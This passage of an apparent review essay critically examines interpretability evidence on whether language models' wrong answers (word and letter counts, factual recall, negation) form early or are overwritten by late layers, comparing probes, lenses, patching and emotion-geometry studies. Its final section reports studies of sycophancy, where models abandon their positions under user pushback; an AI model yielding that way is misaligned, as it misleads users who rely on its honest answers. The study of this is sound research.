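In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the MLP never produces "10" or corrects a wrong answer at any other length. It also causes an error at eight words, the only length for which "8" is correct. The count might still be available, since zeroing can disturb later layers and other components may also promote the wrong number. But the experiment gives no evidence that the correct count was present and overwritten.

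Llama-3.2-3B does much better with the averaged output, giving the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 words and missing by one for the others. Both interventions also move the logit margin towards the right answer at every length. A fixed average cannot vary with the length of the list, so the rise in the answers from 8 to 14 must come from the rest of the model. This resembles a late bias, in which later layers use the count but something pushes the answer towards a particular number.

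This result is the strongest evidence in the study for a readout-stage account. However, the model's answers only collapse to "14" from ten words onward, so its correct answers for lists of eight and nine words are weak evidence of repair. The clearest correction is at eleven words, and the answer for the original ten-word list is still wrong.

### Where the error is set up

The MLP may write the wrong number and still not explain why some prompts fail and others succeed. Venkatesh tested this by wording the instruction five ways for the same list of ten apples and applying the lens around layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B.

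| Instruction | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally the occurrences of…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| List first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Count 'apple' in…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the first two wordings, "10" ranks highest before layer 26, but only the first gives the wrong answer. The states must already differ in some other way before they reach the MLP, so something upstream of the MLP triggers the late error.

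The MLP raises the logit of the wrong answer, "14", relative to "10" by 1.75 with the first wording and by 1.06 with the second. These measurements suggest a difference of degree, although Venkatesh describes the MLP as firing only for the first wording. "10" may have had a larger lead before the layer with the second wording. Reporting the margin at that point would settle this.

Changing the separator has a larger effect. With commas, newlines or vertical bars between the words, Llama-3.2-3B answers correctly, and the MLP favours "10" by 2.13 to 4.13. The newlines and bars worked without a change to the instruction, so the separator itself matters. The repeated item also matters, at least in Llama-3.2-1B, which answers 8 for ten copies of each of five different words and letters, but 10 for ten ones or ten zeros, and 9 for ten sevens.

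These results support the view that the format is determined in the intermediate representation, regardless of where the count goes wrong. Copying the states at the list positions, before layer 22, from a run with the second wording into a run with the first could show whether those states contain the trigger. The lists are identical, so the positions would match word for word.

The paraphrases also show that the late MLP that writes "14" is not responsible for all of this model's miscounts. Three of the five wordings produce an error, but two of those errors are the answer 8, which already leads before layer 26. Venkatesh acknowledges that his mechanistic analysis uses a single prompt per condition. He repeated the behavioural tests with ten random seeds, but the model always picks the most probable token, so each run only repeats the same computation.

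### More prompts and larger models

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with many more prompts, found the same mismatch between probes and answers. The study probed seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 520 lists of common words, 40 for each length from 3 to 15. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right count in 85% to 96% of cases. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 7%.

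Length still grows with the count in these lists, so the main confound remains. A probe trained on lists of up to ten words also predicted about 10 for longer lists, whatever their length. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that no single count direction extends to any number, and that a successful probe does not show what the unembedding reads. Dai and Fan found that probes trained on short lists lost the exact count once lists became too long for the models, but part of that loss may come from the probe.

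Another control shows that these percentages are weak evidence about the readout. Ait Hou and colleagues trained the same kind of probe to recover the number the model actually gave. When the model was wrong, the probe succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time, although the last state completely determines the model's next token through the unembedding. So a probe can recover the right count more reliably than the wrong answer, even when the model is about to give the wrong answer.

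Reversing a late MLP's output and halving its size corrected six of eight errors by Qwen2.5-32B in a first test, using the best layer. The rate was only 20% in a test on all 102 errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, with the best layer repeatedly chosen on half of the errors and tested on the other half. It was 25% in Qwen2.5-14B and 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, where an early test on eight errors had suggested 69%. Across a larger set of lists, the change corrected 84 answers in Qwen but made 182 correct answers wrong.

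This study does not directly test Venkatesh's late MLP, because its models make different errors on different lists. But it shows that a few prompts can mislead researchers who use them both to find a component and to measure its effect.

### Counting letters in a word

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues make a similar claim about counting letters in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). They asked models to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", using 10,000 prompts split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly.

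For each letter and layer, Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the count. In Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy depended on where they applied it:

| What the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token of the word | Count within that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Above 80% in most layers |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% in all layers |

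The drop at the end of the prompt suggests that some information about the count never reaches the last position, where the model produces its answer, and so that part of the failure is in the representation there. But the probe at that position is still far more accurate than the model's own answers, so information loss alone does not explain the failure.

These probes largely avoid the problem with Venkatesh's, because a higher count does not necessarily mean a longer prompt. A word with three of a letter need not take up more tokens than a word with one. No word appears in both the training and test sets, which stops the probe from memorising answers. Datta and colleagues argue that this makes further control tasks unnecessary.

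A probe could still gain some accuracy from word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. It could also learn that the ending "-ness" contributes two s's and apply this to words outside its training set. Length alone is unlikely to give 80% accuracy, because among words of the same length, many contain a given letter once and many contain it twice. Matching word lengths across counts would be a simple way to check.

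### Does the right letter count lose probability?

To find where the failure arises, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers. They measured the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the right one. This gap widened in the last two layers, by the following amounts:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
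| Attention in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

In Llama, the final MLP accounts for nearly all of the late change. The 7.5 is an amount of probability, not the percentage of errors this MLP causes. In Qwen, the final MLP contributes less than half of the total.

Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer, but the gap can widen while the right answer becomes more likely. Suppose the lens gives the wrong answer a probability of 1.2% and the right answer 1.0% at one layer, then 48% and 40% at a later one. The gap grows from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, yet the right answer has become forty times as likely and the logit margin between the two has not changed. The gap must also be positive by the final layer, because the sample contains only wrong answers. Plotting the logit margin at each layer would show whether late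 layers shift the balance towards the wrong answer or only make an existing preference visible.

Datta and colleagues' patching experiments use logit margins, but only on prompts where the model already favours the right answer. They found no attention head that specialises in carrying the letter count, but they did find one late head in Qwen that consistently worked against the right answer. Such heads can oppose an answer even when the model succeeds, so this finding does not establish why it fails. They also did not test whether removing the final MLP from failing runs would restore the right answer.

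### Unused or overwritten?

A model can represent a count internally without that count ever having been its answer. *RepProbe* raised this possibility for video models, and repairs to text models provide some evidence for it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* used passages that separately varied the number of animals to count, the number of other animals and the length of the text. Its probes recovered the count almost perfectly from the average state at the positions of the animals to be counted, which rules out text length as the only explanation. But the researcher did part of the task by selecting those animals, and the average may itself reveal how many vectors went into it.

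The study then retrained only the nine rows of Qwen3-8B's unembedding for digits. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits, but fell from 7.2% to 0% when it could write freely. When the study instead trained small changes to where the attention heads attend and what they pass on, accuracy in free writing rose to 83.1%. This suggests that the fault is in how the count reaches the last position, rather than in the unembedding alone. The evidence is not conclusive, because the training may have taught the model a new way to count.

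For repeated words, Venkatesh's ablation supports the view that the error arises at readout in Llama-3.2-3B, where a late MLP pushes the answer away from a roughly correct count. In Llama-3.2-1B, he shows that a late MLP writes "8", but not that it overwrites a correct answer. For letters, Datta and colleagues provide better evidence that the count is represented, and signs that some of it is lost before the last position. Their evidence that late layers then suppress it is only correlational.

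## When a model misstates a fact, was the right answer available earlier?

Factual questions avoid the main problem with the counting probes, because the answer to "In which city was she born?" does not grow with the length of the prompt. The answer is also absent from the prompt, so a model that represents it must have retrieved it from its weights. But a probe may still predict the answer from the kind of question, for example by predicting Tokyo for anyone with a Japanese name.

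### Deciding that an answer was readable

*On the Tip of the Tongue* tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and works. The models answered 14% to 28% correctly. The study tracks the first token of the right answer and counts a question as a failure if any other token containing a letter or digit ends up with a higher score.

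To decide whether the right answer was readable earlier, the study compares it with up to eight decoys, which are the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type. It decodes the layers between 40% and 90% of the network's depth and records each token's highest score across them. The right answer counts as readable if its highest score beats that of every decoy.

The study repeats this with three readers: the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe that scores how well a candidate token fits a state. The probe is trained to prefer right answers to decoys. The control is the same kind of probe, trained with a randomly chosen candidate marked as right.

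| Reader | Share of failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| Logit lens, tuned lens and trained probe all agree | 10–16% |

The control does about as well as picking one of nine candidates at random, which would succeed 11% of the time. The real readers do better, but their results often differ on individual questions. Of the failures that either the logit lens or the tuned lens marked as readable, both lenses marked only 36% to 59%. The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13% of failures were readable by all three readers, compared with about 5% expected if their successes were independent.

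An answer that is readable in this sense only has to beat the decoys, which may not include the wrong answer the model eventually gives. The test therefore can't show that the right answer was ahead of the wrong one until late layers overrode it.

The readers might also succeed by favouring common answers. If a question asks for an occupation, "politician" may score higher than "botanist" and seven other decoys, whoever the question is about. The random-label control does not rule this out, because it chooses its "right" answer from the candidates with equal probability, so common answers are no more likely to be right. Applying each reader to the state from another question of the same type would show how much of its success depends on the particular fact.

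### Raising the support for the right answer

The study then asked what it would take to correct the failures. Let $\hat h$ be the final state after normalisation and $u$ the right answer's row in the unembedding, scaled to length 1. The answer's support is $\hat h \cdot u$. The intervention sets this support to $T$, its median over the questions that the model answers correctly:

$$\hat h' = \hat h + (T - \hat h\cdot u)\,u$$

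This put the right token first in most failures, except in the smallest Qwen3 model:

| Model family | Share of failures corrected at the first token |
|---|---|
| Llama | 83.0% (3.2-1B), 83.0% (3.2-3B), 92.2% (3.2-3B, instruction-tuned), 84.9% (3.1-8B) |
| Mistral | 87.0% (7B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.7% (3B), 90.6% (3B, instruction-tuned), 89.3% (7B) |
| Qwen3 base | 47.0% (0.6B), 56.9% (1.7B), 75.1% (4B), 73.2% (8B), 85.4% (14B) |

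In the eight original models, moving the state equally far in a random direction corrected at most 0.6% of errors. When the wrong answer's support was lowered to the level that runners-up have in successful cases, only 3% to 8% of errors were corrected.

These high rates are not evidence that the models had the right answer, because the edit acts after every layer has run and the researcher supplies the answer. The edit would presumably promote a decoy answer just as well, and comparing it with a random direction does not test this. The edit also worked less well on failures where the right answer had been readable. When the study paired readable and unreadable failures with similar logit margins, those readable with the logit lens recovered 7 to 16 percentage points less often in all eight models. If a readable answer were one that the model had almost given, we would expect these failures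 to recover more often.

Correcting the first token often leaves the rest of the answer wrong, because many names can begin with the same token. When the eight models continued writing after the edit, they gave a fully correct answer in 31% to 38% of the failures.

Wrong answers also have an advantage that does not depend on the question. The study averaged the final states of all 500 prompts and scored the tokens with this average. In 67% to 82% of failures, the wrong answer scored higher than the right one. Scores from the average state tended to be higher for more frequent tokens, but removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures.

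### A division of models that came from a coding error

An earlier version of the study divided the models into "answer-limited" ones, where the right answer had too little support, and "alternative-limited" ones, where its competitor had too much. In Qwen2.5-3B, raising the right answer's support had seemed to change almost nothing.

The final states behind this result were wrong because common software for running these models returns the last state already normalised, and the study's code normalised it again. Normalisation rescales the whole vector and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and applying these weights twice can change which token leads. Suppose the last state is $(4, 1)$, the weights are 1 and 3, and the first entry supports the right answer and the second the wrong one. After one normalisation the entries are in the ratio 4 to 3, so the right answer leads, but a second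 normalisation changes the ratio to 4 to 9, which puts the wrong answer ahead.

The top token computed from the doubly normalised states matched the model's real top token in only 16% of cases for Qwen2.5-3B and at most 88% for the other models. With a single normalisation, the match rate was 96% to 100%, and raising the right answer's support corrected 90.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures. The new version also changed the prompts and the set of failures, so the coding error may not account for the whole difference. Comparing the reconstructed output with the real one on 50 prompts was enough to expose the error.

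Raising the right answer's logit also raises the wrong answer's if their rows in the unembedding point partly the same way. Suppose both rows have length 1, the right answer has a logit of 4, and the wrong one has 9. An edit that raises the right answer's logit to $T = 10$ adds 6. If the rows have a cosine of 0.1, the wrong answer gains 0.6, and the right one wins by 10 to 9.6. If the cosine is 0.3, the wrong answer gains 1.8 and stays ahead at 10.8.

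In the eight original models, 7% to 16% of failures are of the second kind. Among the Qwen3 models, the share falls from 51% at 0.6 billion parameters to 14% at 14 billion. The calculation never wrongly predicted that an edit would fail, but this follows from algebra and is not evidence of what originally caused the error.

The new version also withdrew a claim that the effect was in late layers. The earlier patching had summed recorded contributions from different components without running the network on the changed activations, so later layers could not respond to the change.

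### The same question in another format

The corrected patching uses pairs of prompts that ask the same question in different formats, such as "Question: … Answer:" and "… The answer is". The model answers correctly in one format and fails in the other. The patching copies activations at the last position from the successful prompt into the failing one, then runs the rest of the network. The control copies them from a successful prompt about a different fact. The table shows how often the right token ranked first after patching in the eight original models.

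| What is copied | From the same fact | From a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the start of the last quarter of the layers | 56–89% | 0–12% |
| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% | 0–36% |
| Attention and MLP outputs in a middle band of equal size | 39–74% | Not reported |

The same late layers usually produce the right answer when given the state from the successful prompt. So in most of these pairs, the difference that matters has already reached the last position three-quarters of the way through the network. This supports a representation-stage account relative to that layer. The middle-band results also support it, since the late layers are not held fixed and still produce the right answer in many cases.

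The experiment does not show which variable differs, because the copied state contains both the fact and the format. A state copied from a different question also contains that question's answer, so the control cannot show whether changing only the format information would have been enough.

In a further test on readable failures, the study removed the right answer's direction from the middle-layer state where the logit lens read it most strongly. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. But anything left along the right answer's direction reaches the unembedding directly, so removing it would lower that answer's logit even if no later layer used it.

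### Late layers that correct a wrong preference

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which models' middle layers lean towards a wrong answer before the late layers produce the right one. The main test uses 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. For example, one prompt might say that visitors may enter and the other that they may not, with "yes" and "no" as the candidate answers.

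At each layer $k$, Deng uses the logit lens to find the margin of one candidate over the other in both prompts, $m_a(k)$ and $m_b(k)$, and takes the difference:

$$\mathrm{DiD}(k) = m_a(k) - m_b(k)$$

This difference in differences cancels any general preference for "yes" that the two prompts share. Its sign at the last layer gives the model's decision. The "wrong-dip" is the furthest the curve gets from zero on the side opposite that final sign, between 25% and 90% of the network's depth.

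Suppose the final margins for "yes" are $+3$ when visitors may enter and $-3$ when they may not, so the final difference is $+6$. If the margins at some middle layer are $+1$ and $+2$, the difference there is $-1$, and the dip is at least 1. Yet "yes" leads in both prompts at that layer, which is the right answer when visitors may enter. A dip therefore means that negation moves the margin in the wrong direction in the middle layers, which can still favour the right answer in one of the prompts. Because the dip is the largest excursion over many layers, a curve that only fluctuates around zero will also show small dips.

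The size of the dip depends heavily on how it is measured. A tuned lens trained on similar prompts made the dip smaller, but it returned with a lens trained on general text. Deng suggests that the first lens had learned to correct the dip, which fits the known tendency of tuned lenses to hide intermediate answers. Deng also copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and decoded them with the model's own later layers. For Llama, the dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with this method.

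Deng treats the second measure as causal and uses it for all comparisons between model families. This measure shows what the later layers would do with a state in a neutral prompt. But in the original prompt, those layers can also attend to earlier positions, so the wrong preference might never affect the output.

By this measure, instruction tuning made the dip larger in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more, and slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B. Nearly all final answers were right in both families. Dips were also larger on prompts about who did what to whom than on prompts with negation (0.47 versus 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B).

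### Weakening the late layers

If late layers correct these answers, weakening those layers should bring the errors back. Deng scaled the last 15% of layers' contributions to the residual stream by 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Even at 0, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. The changed answers were concentrated among the items with the largest dips. For negation, 11% of answers changed in the third of items with the largest dips, and none changed in the third with the smallest. For the prompts about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%.

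This test is not fully independent of the logit-lens test for dips. Multiplying by 0 passes the state at 85% of the network's depth directly to the final normalisation and unembedding, just as the logit lens does. Deng's window for finding dips runs to 90%, so it includes that layer. Any item whose decision changes at this setting therefore has a dip by definition.

Damaging the weights is a better test. Deng compressed the late MLPs by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations. In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters, items with large dips were 3 to 7 times as likely to change. The dips did not predict the errors caused by storing all the weights at lower precision, so they do not simply mark items that any damage would affect.

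The link to late layers is less specific in larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, pruning the middle layers also had a larger effect on items with larger dips. If damaging the late layers changes an answer, the answer depended on those layers, but this doesn't show that the state before them favoured a wrong answer, since it may not have clearly favoured any.

### The right answer with the wrong letter

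When a model picks a wrong option from a list, the late correction may have failed, or the model may favour the right option but attach it to the wrong letter. Deng calls the second case an interface failure. To tell the two cases apart, Deng wrote 96 pairs of short scenarios with the same two options, labelled A and B, and scored the answers in different ways.

When the models wrote their answers freely, Llama-3-8B was right on 54% of the pairs and Qwen2.5-7B on 69%. When Deng ignored the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each option, accuracy rose to 85% in Llama but only to 72% in Qwen. Most of Llama's errors on this task, but few of Qwen's, therefore seem to come from failing to connect an answer to its label.

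The failures also affected different items. With the late layers weakened and the options scored by their text, Qwen changed its answer on 48% of the third of items with the largest dips and on none of the third with the smallest. When Deng scored the option letters instead, the changes were concentrated among items with small dips. This is good evidence for two kinds of failure in Qwen. In Llama, weakening the late layers changed only 2.4% of the text-scored answers, too few to repeat the comparison.

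In any study that applies a lens to answer letters, a model could hold the right content throughout and still show a late rise in the wrong letter, if it fails at the step that links content to letter.

### Errors that form early

Fan and colleagues report that wrong answers usually form early in Qwen3-Omni. They chose 73 sound clips for which the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly from the audio but wrongly from its own caption. They used the logit lens to find the layer where the wrong concept first became dominant in the caption run.

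The median takeover came at 12% of the network's depth, and 46 of the 73 came in roughly the first third. In 84.9% of cases the takeover came before the output layer, but that figure alone is weak evidence of early error, because it would include a takeover in the second-to-last layer.

The earlier dates are also doubtful because, as Fan and colleagues warn, the lens is noisy in early layers. In one of their controls, they replaced the clip with silence. In the first third of the network, the lens picked the right option 41% of the time with the real clip and 38% with silence, compared with 25% for guessing. Early readings therefore reflect the wording of the question and options more than the clip, and an early lead for a wrong word may also reflect that wording.

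The choice of clips also makes an early error likely. A caption may leave out the detail that the question depends on, in which case the right answer is never available to the late layers. For instance, the caption of a roaring sound led the model to answer "wolf" instead of "lion".

In a test from the same study that is closer to ordinary factual recall, Fan and colleagues took 87 trivia questions that the model answered correctly when they were written but incorrectly when they were spoken. The right answer appeared in the middle layers for 83% of the questions in written form and 62% in spoken form. So the model sometimes failed to retrieve the answer from speech, but in more than half of the spoken cases the answer was readable in the middle layers and the output was still wrong.

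### How right and wrong answers settle

The sudden jump that Rana found points to different timing, as it comes about halfway through the network or later. Right and wrong answers follow the same course. Rana's average for each answer includes states from questions the model got wrong, so a person it wrongly calls Chilean counts towards the average for Chile. At 90% of the network's depth, the nearest average to a question's state matched the model's own answer in 86% to 94% of cases.

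When Rana instead grouped the states by the true answer and averaged each group, the nearest average was that of the true answer in 61% to 75% of cases. The models answered 48% to 67% of the plainly worded questions correctly. The gap is 6 to 13 percentage points, so the states seem to contain some information about the truth that the models' answers don't reflect. But the two figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from a choice among 10 to 24 candidates and also covers reworded questions.

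In the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 52% to 60% of the wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model chose the right answer from a list of four options in at least three of four orderings of the list. The rate was only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B, and independent guesses would pass this test about 5% of the time, so there is almost no evidence that the small model had information about the questions it got wrong. The larger models probably had some relevant information, though they may have selected some answers only by ruling out implausible options.

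In near misses, the right answer's average was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the layer where answers become readable. For other errors, its median rank was between 4 and 8. In at least one model, the median rank for near misses was 1, so in at least half of them the state was closest to the right answer's average and the model still gave another answer. Rana's description of the right answer in near misses as a close runner-up doesn't fit these cases. Some of them may be real late reversals, but others may be noise, because the nearest average at that layer matched the model's eventual answer in only 67% to 83% of cases.

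### How often each pattern occurs

These studies measure different things on differently selected cases, so their percentages cannot be combined into an overall rate. The table gives the most useful figure for each pattern.

| Pattern | Tasks and models | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer readable by all three readers, another token wins | PopQA, eight models of 1–8 billion parameters | 10–16% of failures |
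| Another format of the same question succeeds | Same | At most 4–13% of failures |
| Model picks the right answer from a list | Wikidata facts, three models of 7–9 billion | 52–60% of wrong answers |
| Right answer needs the last 15% of layers | Negation, Qwen2.5-7B | About 3% of answers |
| Wrong concept takes over before the output layer | Captions of 73 selected clips, Qwen3-Omni | 85% of wrong answers |

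The second row is based on *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which searched all 500 questions in four formats and found only 18 to 45 prompt pairs per model where one format succeeded and the other failed. For most PopQA failures, then, no format produced the right answer, and the simplest explanation is that the model never retrieved it. Rana's study found a much higher share of near misses, partly because its questions were easier, with 62 recurring answers, and its test shows the model the right answer.

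Late rescue looks rare on negation and more common on questions about who did what to whom, but both test understanding of a prompt rather than recall of a fact. Deng's results show that late layers can be necessary for a right answer, but not how often this happens in factual recall.

All of these patterns depend on the method used to read the model's states. In Qwen2.5-3B, the logit lens found a readable answer in 23% of failures and the tuned lens in 33%. In Llama, Deng's dip almost disappeared when the model's own later layers decoded the states. Rana removed from Llama-3.1-8B's states every direction that the unembedding uses for the names of the 62 answers, and the nearest average still identified the model's answer 94% of the time. The logit lens can therefore miss much of the information about an answer.

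## Can two models share a geometry and behave in opposite ways?

Two separately trained models are harder to compare than two prompts given to the same model, because each model has its own coordinates and its own later layers. One way around this is to compare how each model arranges a set of concepts relative to one another. Jeong did this in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* and found two models that arrange emotions similarly but respond very differently when a user pushes back. He concludes that the difference in behaviour must arise in later layers, but the data support a much weaker claim.

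### Comparing tables of distances

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) lists the distances between all pairs of concepts in one model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the approach to neuroscience in 2008 as representational similarity analysis.

Suppose a model's average states for texts about happiness, calm and anger are $(2, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-3, 0)$ after we subtract the mean of the three. The cosine between happiness and calm is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so their distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine, is 0.68. The table shows all three distances in this model and in two others, whose vectors may have any number of entries.

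| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and calm | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.87 |
| Happiness and anger | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Calm and anger | 1.71 | 1.77 | 0.83 |

The last step is to correlate the columns, usually by rank. The pairs are in the same order in models 1 and 2, so their rank correlation is 1. In model 3, happiness and calm are furthest apart, and its correlation with the other two is $-0.5$. Rotating all of a model's vectors, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change the distances.

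Two networks can compute the same function and still have dissimilar RDMs, just as they can score as dissimilar under CKA. In a network with only linear layers, for example, one layer can stretch its output in some direction and the next can undo the stretch. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that, for such networks, the correlation between RDMs reliably reflects what two networks compute only if other constraints force every solution to have the same table of distances. Otherwise, the correlation changes unpredictably while the function stays the same.

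Comparisons of non-linear networks can be misleading in a similar way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* compared small networks trained to output two features each. Two networks that both computed a complex feature (whether a sum is odd or even) looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features.

A low correlation is weak evidence that two models work differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* reports many dissimilar representations that supported a task about equally well. A correlation close to 1 is more informative, but two models can hold equally useful information and still answer differently.

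### Twenty-one emotions in twelve models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jeong built on this work by testing whether small models share such representations, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. He gave the models short passages that described someone in the third person and conveyed one of 20 emotions, such as anger or pride. A 21st category was neutral.

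Jeong recorded the state at the last token of each passage, averaged the states for each category, and subtracted the mean of the 21 averages. He then compared the models at one layer each, the one where the average cosine between the 21 vectors was lowest. He describes this as the layer that separates the emotions most, but the criterion measures something else. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ vectors scaled to length 1, the average cosine is

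$$\frac{\left|\sum_i u_i\right|^2 - n}{n(n-1)} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

After centring, the 21 vectors add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, the sum in the formula is zero and the average cosine is exactly $-0.05$, regardless of how the emotions are arranged. The choice of layer may therefore depend more on how similar the vectors' lengths are than on how well the model separates the emotions.

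Each RDM contains 210 pairs of emotions. The instruction-tuned versions of the five models other than Gemma-3 1B had rank correlations with one another of 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. The two Llama models were the most alike. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, so post-training left the arrangement of emotions largely unchanged.

The correlations are high, but all the models read the same passages. Jeong mentions several passages per emotion in his methods section but only 21 passages in total in his appendix. If there was only one per emotion, the RDMs would partly compare particular texts and their wording. Jeong leaves open whether the shared arrangement comes from the training objective, overlapping training data, or how English describes emotions. Comparing the models' RDMs with one based on word overlap between the passages would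 help show how much the models themselves contribute.

Jeong's other experiments show that the arrangement depends strongly on how the vectors are obtained. He compared the emotion vectors from the passages with vectors from text that the same model generated. The table gives the rank correlations between RDMs from one model under different conditions.

| What changed | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
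|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or generating text | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Settings for generating text, such as prompts, token position and layer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Numerical precision (16 or 8 bits) | 0.22 | 0.53 |

A single model can thus have two almost unrelated emotion RDMs, and two models that behave differently can have similar ones if both are given the same passages. An earlier study from the same project, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), also found that a summary measure of how well the emotions are separated varied much less between models when the vectors came from passages than when they came from generated text. Passages may be a poor way to detect differences between models.

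### The pair with opposite flip rates

The behavioural scores come from tests that Jeong (2026) describes in *MTI*. In each of ten scenarios, the model gives an answer and the user objects over five successive turns: a polite objection, a confident counterclaim, an appeal to authority, emotional pressure, and a challenge to the model's competence. The flip rate is the share of scenarios in which the model abandons its position.

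The flip rate was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.20 for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama scored higher on a second test, which asked for answers in a particular format, averaging 0.85 to Qwen's 0.61. Yet their emotion RDMs had a rank correlation of 0.81. Jeong describes this as slightly above the mean for such pairs, but it is slightly below.

Jeong infers that the behavioural difference arises "above, not within, the shared emotion representation", and must come from a later layer that uses this representation. If so, how much a model yields would be determined at the readout stage.

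The contrast in behaviour is fairly uncertain. If we treat the ten scenarios as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are about 44% to 97% for Qwen and 3% to 56% for Llama. Jeong also chose this pair because its scores were so different. The format scores rest on even fewer scenarios, six for Qwen and eight for Llama, because he excluded those that a model could not do.

It is also unclear what kind of yielding the flip rates measure. The emotion study describes factual questions that the model first answers correctly, but Jeong's *MTI* describes debatable opinions, such as whether people work better from home, and detects a change of position by keywords. The difference matters because in *MTI*, Gemma-2 changed its opinion in every scenario but mostly rejected false premises, while Qwen3 never changed its opinion and accepted false premises most often. Neither model in the pair is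 among the ten *MTI* covers.

*MTI* gives flip rates for other models in the emotion study, including 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is 0.30 away from both Qwen's and Llama-3.2's rates. Yet Llama-3.1's emotion RDM correlates with Qwen's at only 0.74, the lowest value among the mature instruction-tuned models, and with Llama-3.2's at 0.92, the highest. If the flip rates are comparable, this is some further evidence that emotion RDMs reflect a model's family more than its tendency to yield.

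### What the shared arrangement leaves open

Jeong did not record the models' states during the pushback conversations, so his measurements do not show whether the two models represent the user's objections in the same way. He nevertheless describes the pair as receiving "the same representational input" and producing opposite outputs.

Even at the layers he measured, the RDMs could not show a difference between models that is constant across the passages. Suppose Models 1 and 2 in the example above each have one more entry, which records a tendency to agree with the user. It is $+5$ for all three emotions in Model 1 and $-5$ for all three in Model 2. Subtracting each model's mean sets this entry to zero, so the RDMs still have a rank correlation of 1. The models could differ greatly at the same layer in the variable that controls yielding, without affecting this comparison.

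An RDM also doesn't measure how strongly an emotion is active in a particular conversation. This could matter because emotion representations seem to affect how readily a model agrees. *The geometry of yes*, a LessWrong post about the work on Claude, reports that suppressing directions for positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Two models might arrange "loving" and "hostile" identically, yet one might activate "loving" much more when a user objects. The behavioural difference would then arise in the emotion representation, even though the models share its geometry.

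Yielding may also depend on a different variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching shows that a user's opinion starts to affect the last position around layer 12 of 32 (38% depth). Jeong compared Llama-3.2 at layer 11 of 28 (39%) with Qwen at layer 15 of 28 (54%). If the user's opinion starts to affect the last position at a similar depth in these models, a variable that controls yielding could already differ between them at the layers where their emotion vectors look alike.

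The arrangement itself may also differ between the two models, since their correlation of 0.81 is clearly below the 0.92 or more between two versions of the same model. Even a small difference can determine behaviour if later layers amplify it. We do not know whether they do, because Jeong did not examine any later layer for this pair or test whether changing an activation changed the behaviour.

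At most, then, the result is evidence that the overall arrangement of these 21 emotions is not the source of the difference. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) makes the general point that comparing RDMs is mainly useful for comparing the structure of two representations, rather than for establishing which feature either one represents.

Jeong acknowledges several of these limits. He writes that a single pair cannot rule out behavioural differences appearing in emotion geometry, and shows only that the strongest difference he had did not appear there. He also says that finding the responsible layer is outside the scope of his study, and that vectors from generated text would have given different results. In his discussion, he limits his claim to saying that the emotion representation is not the source of the difference. But he still places the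 difference downstream, which does not follow from that claim.

### Why rescaling does not correct for anisotropy

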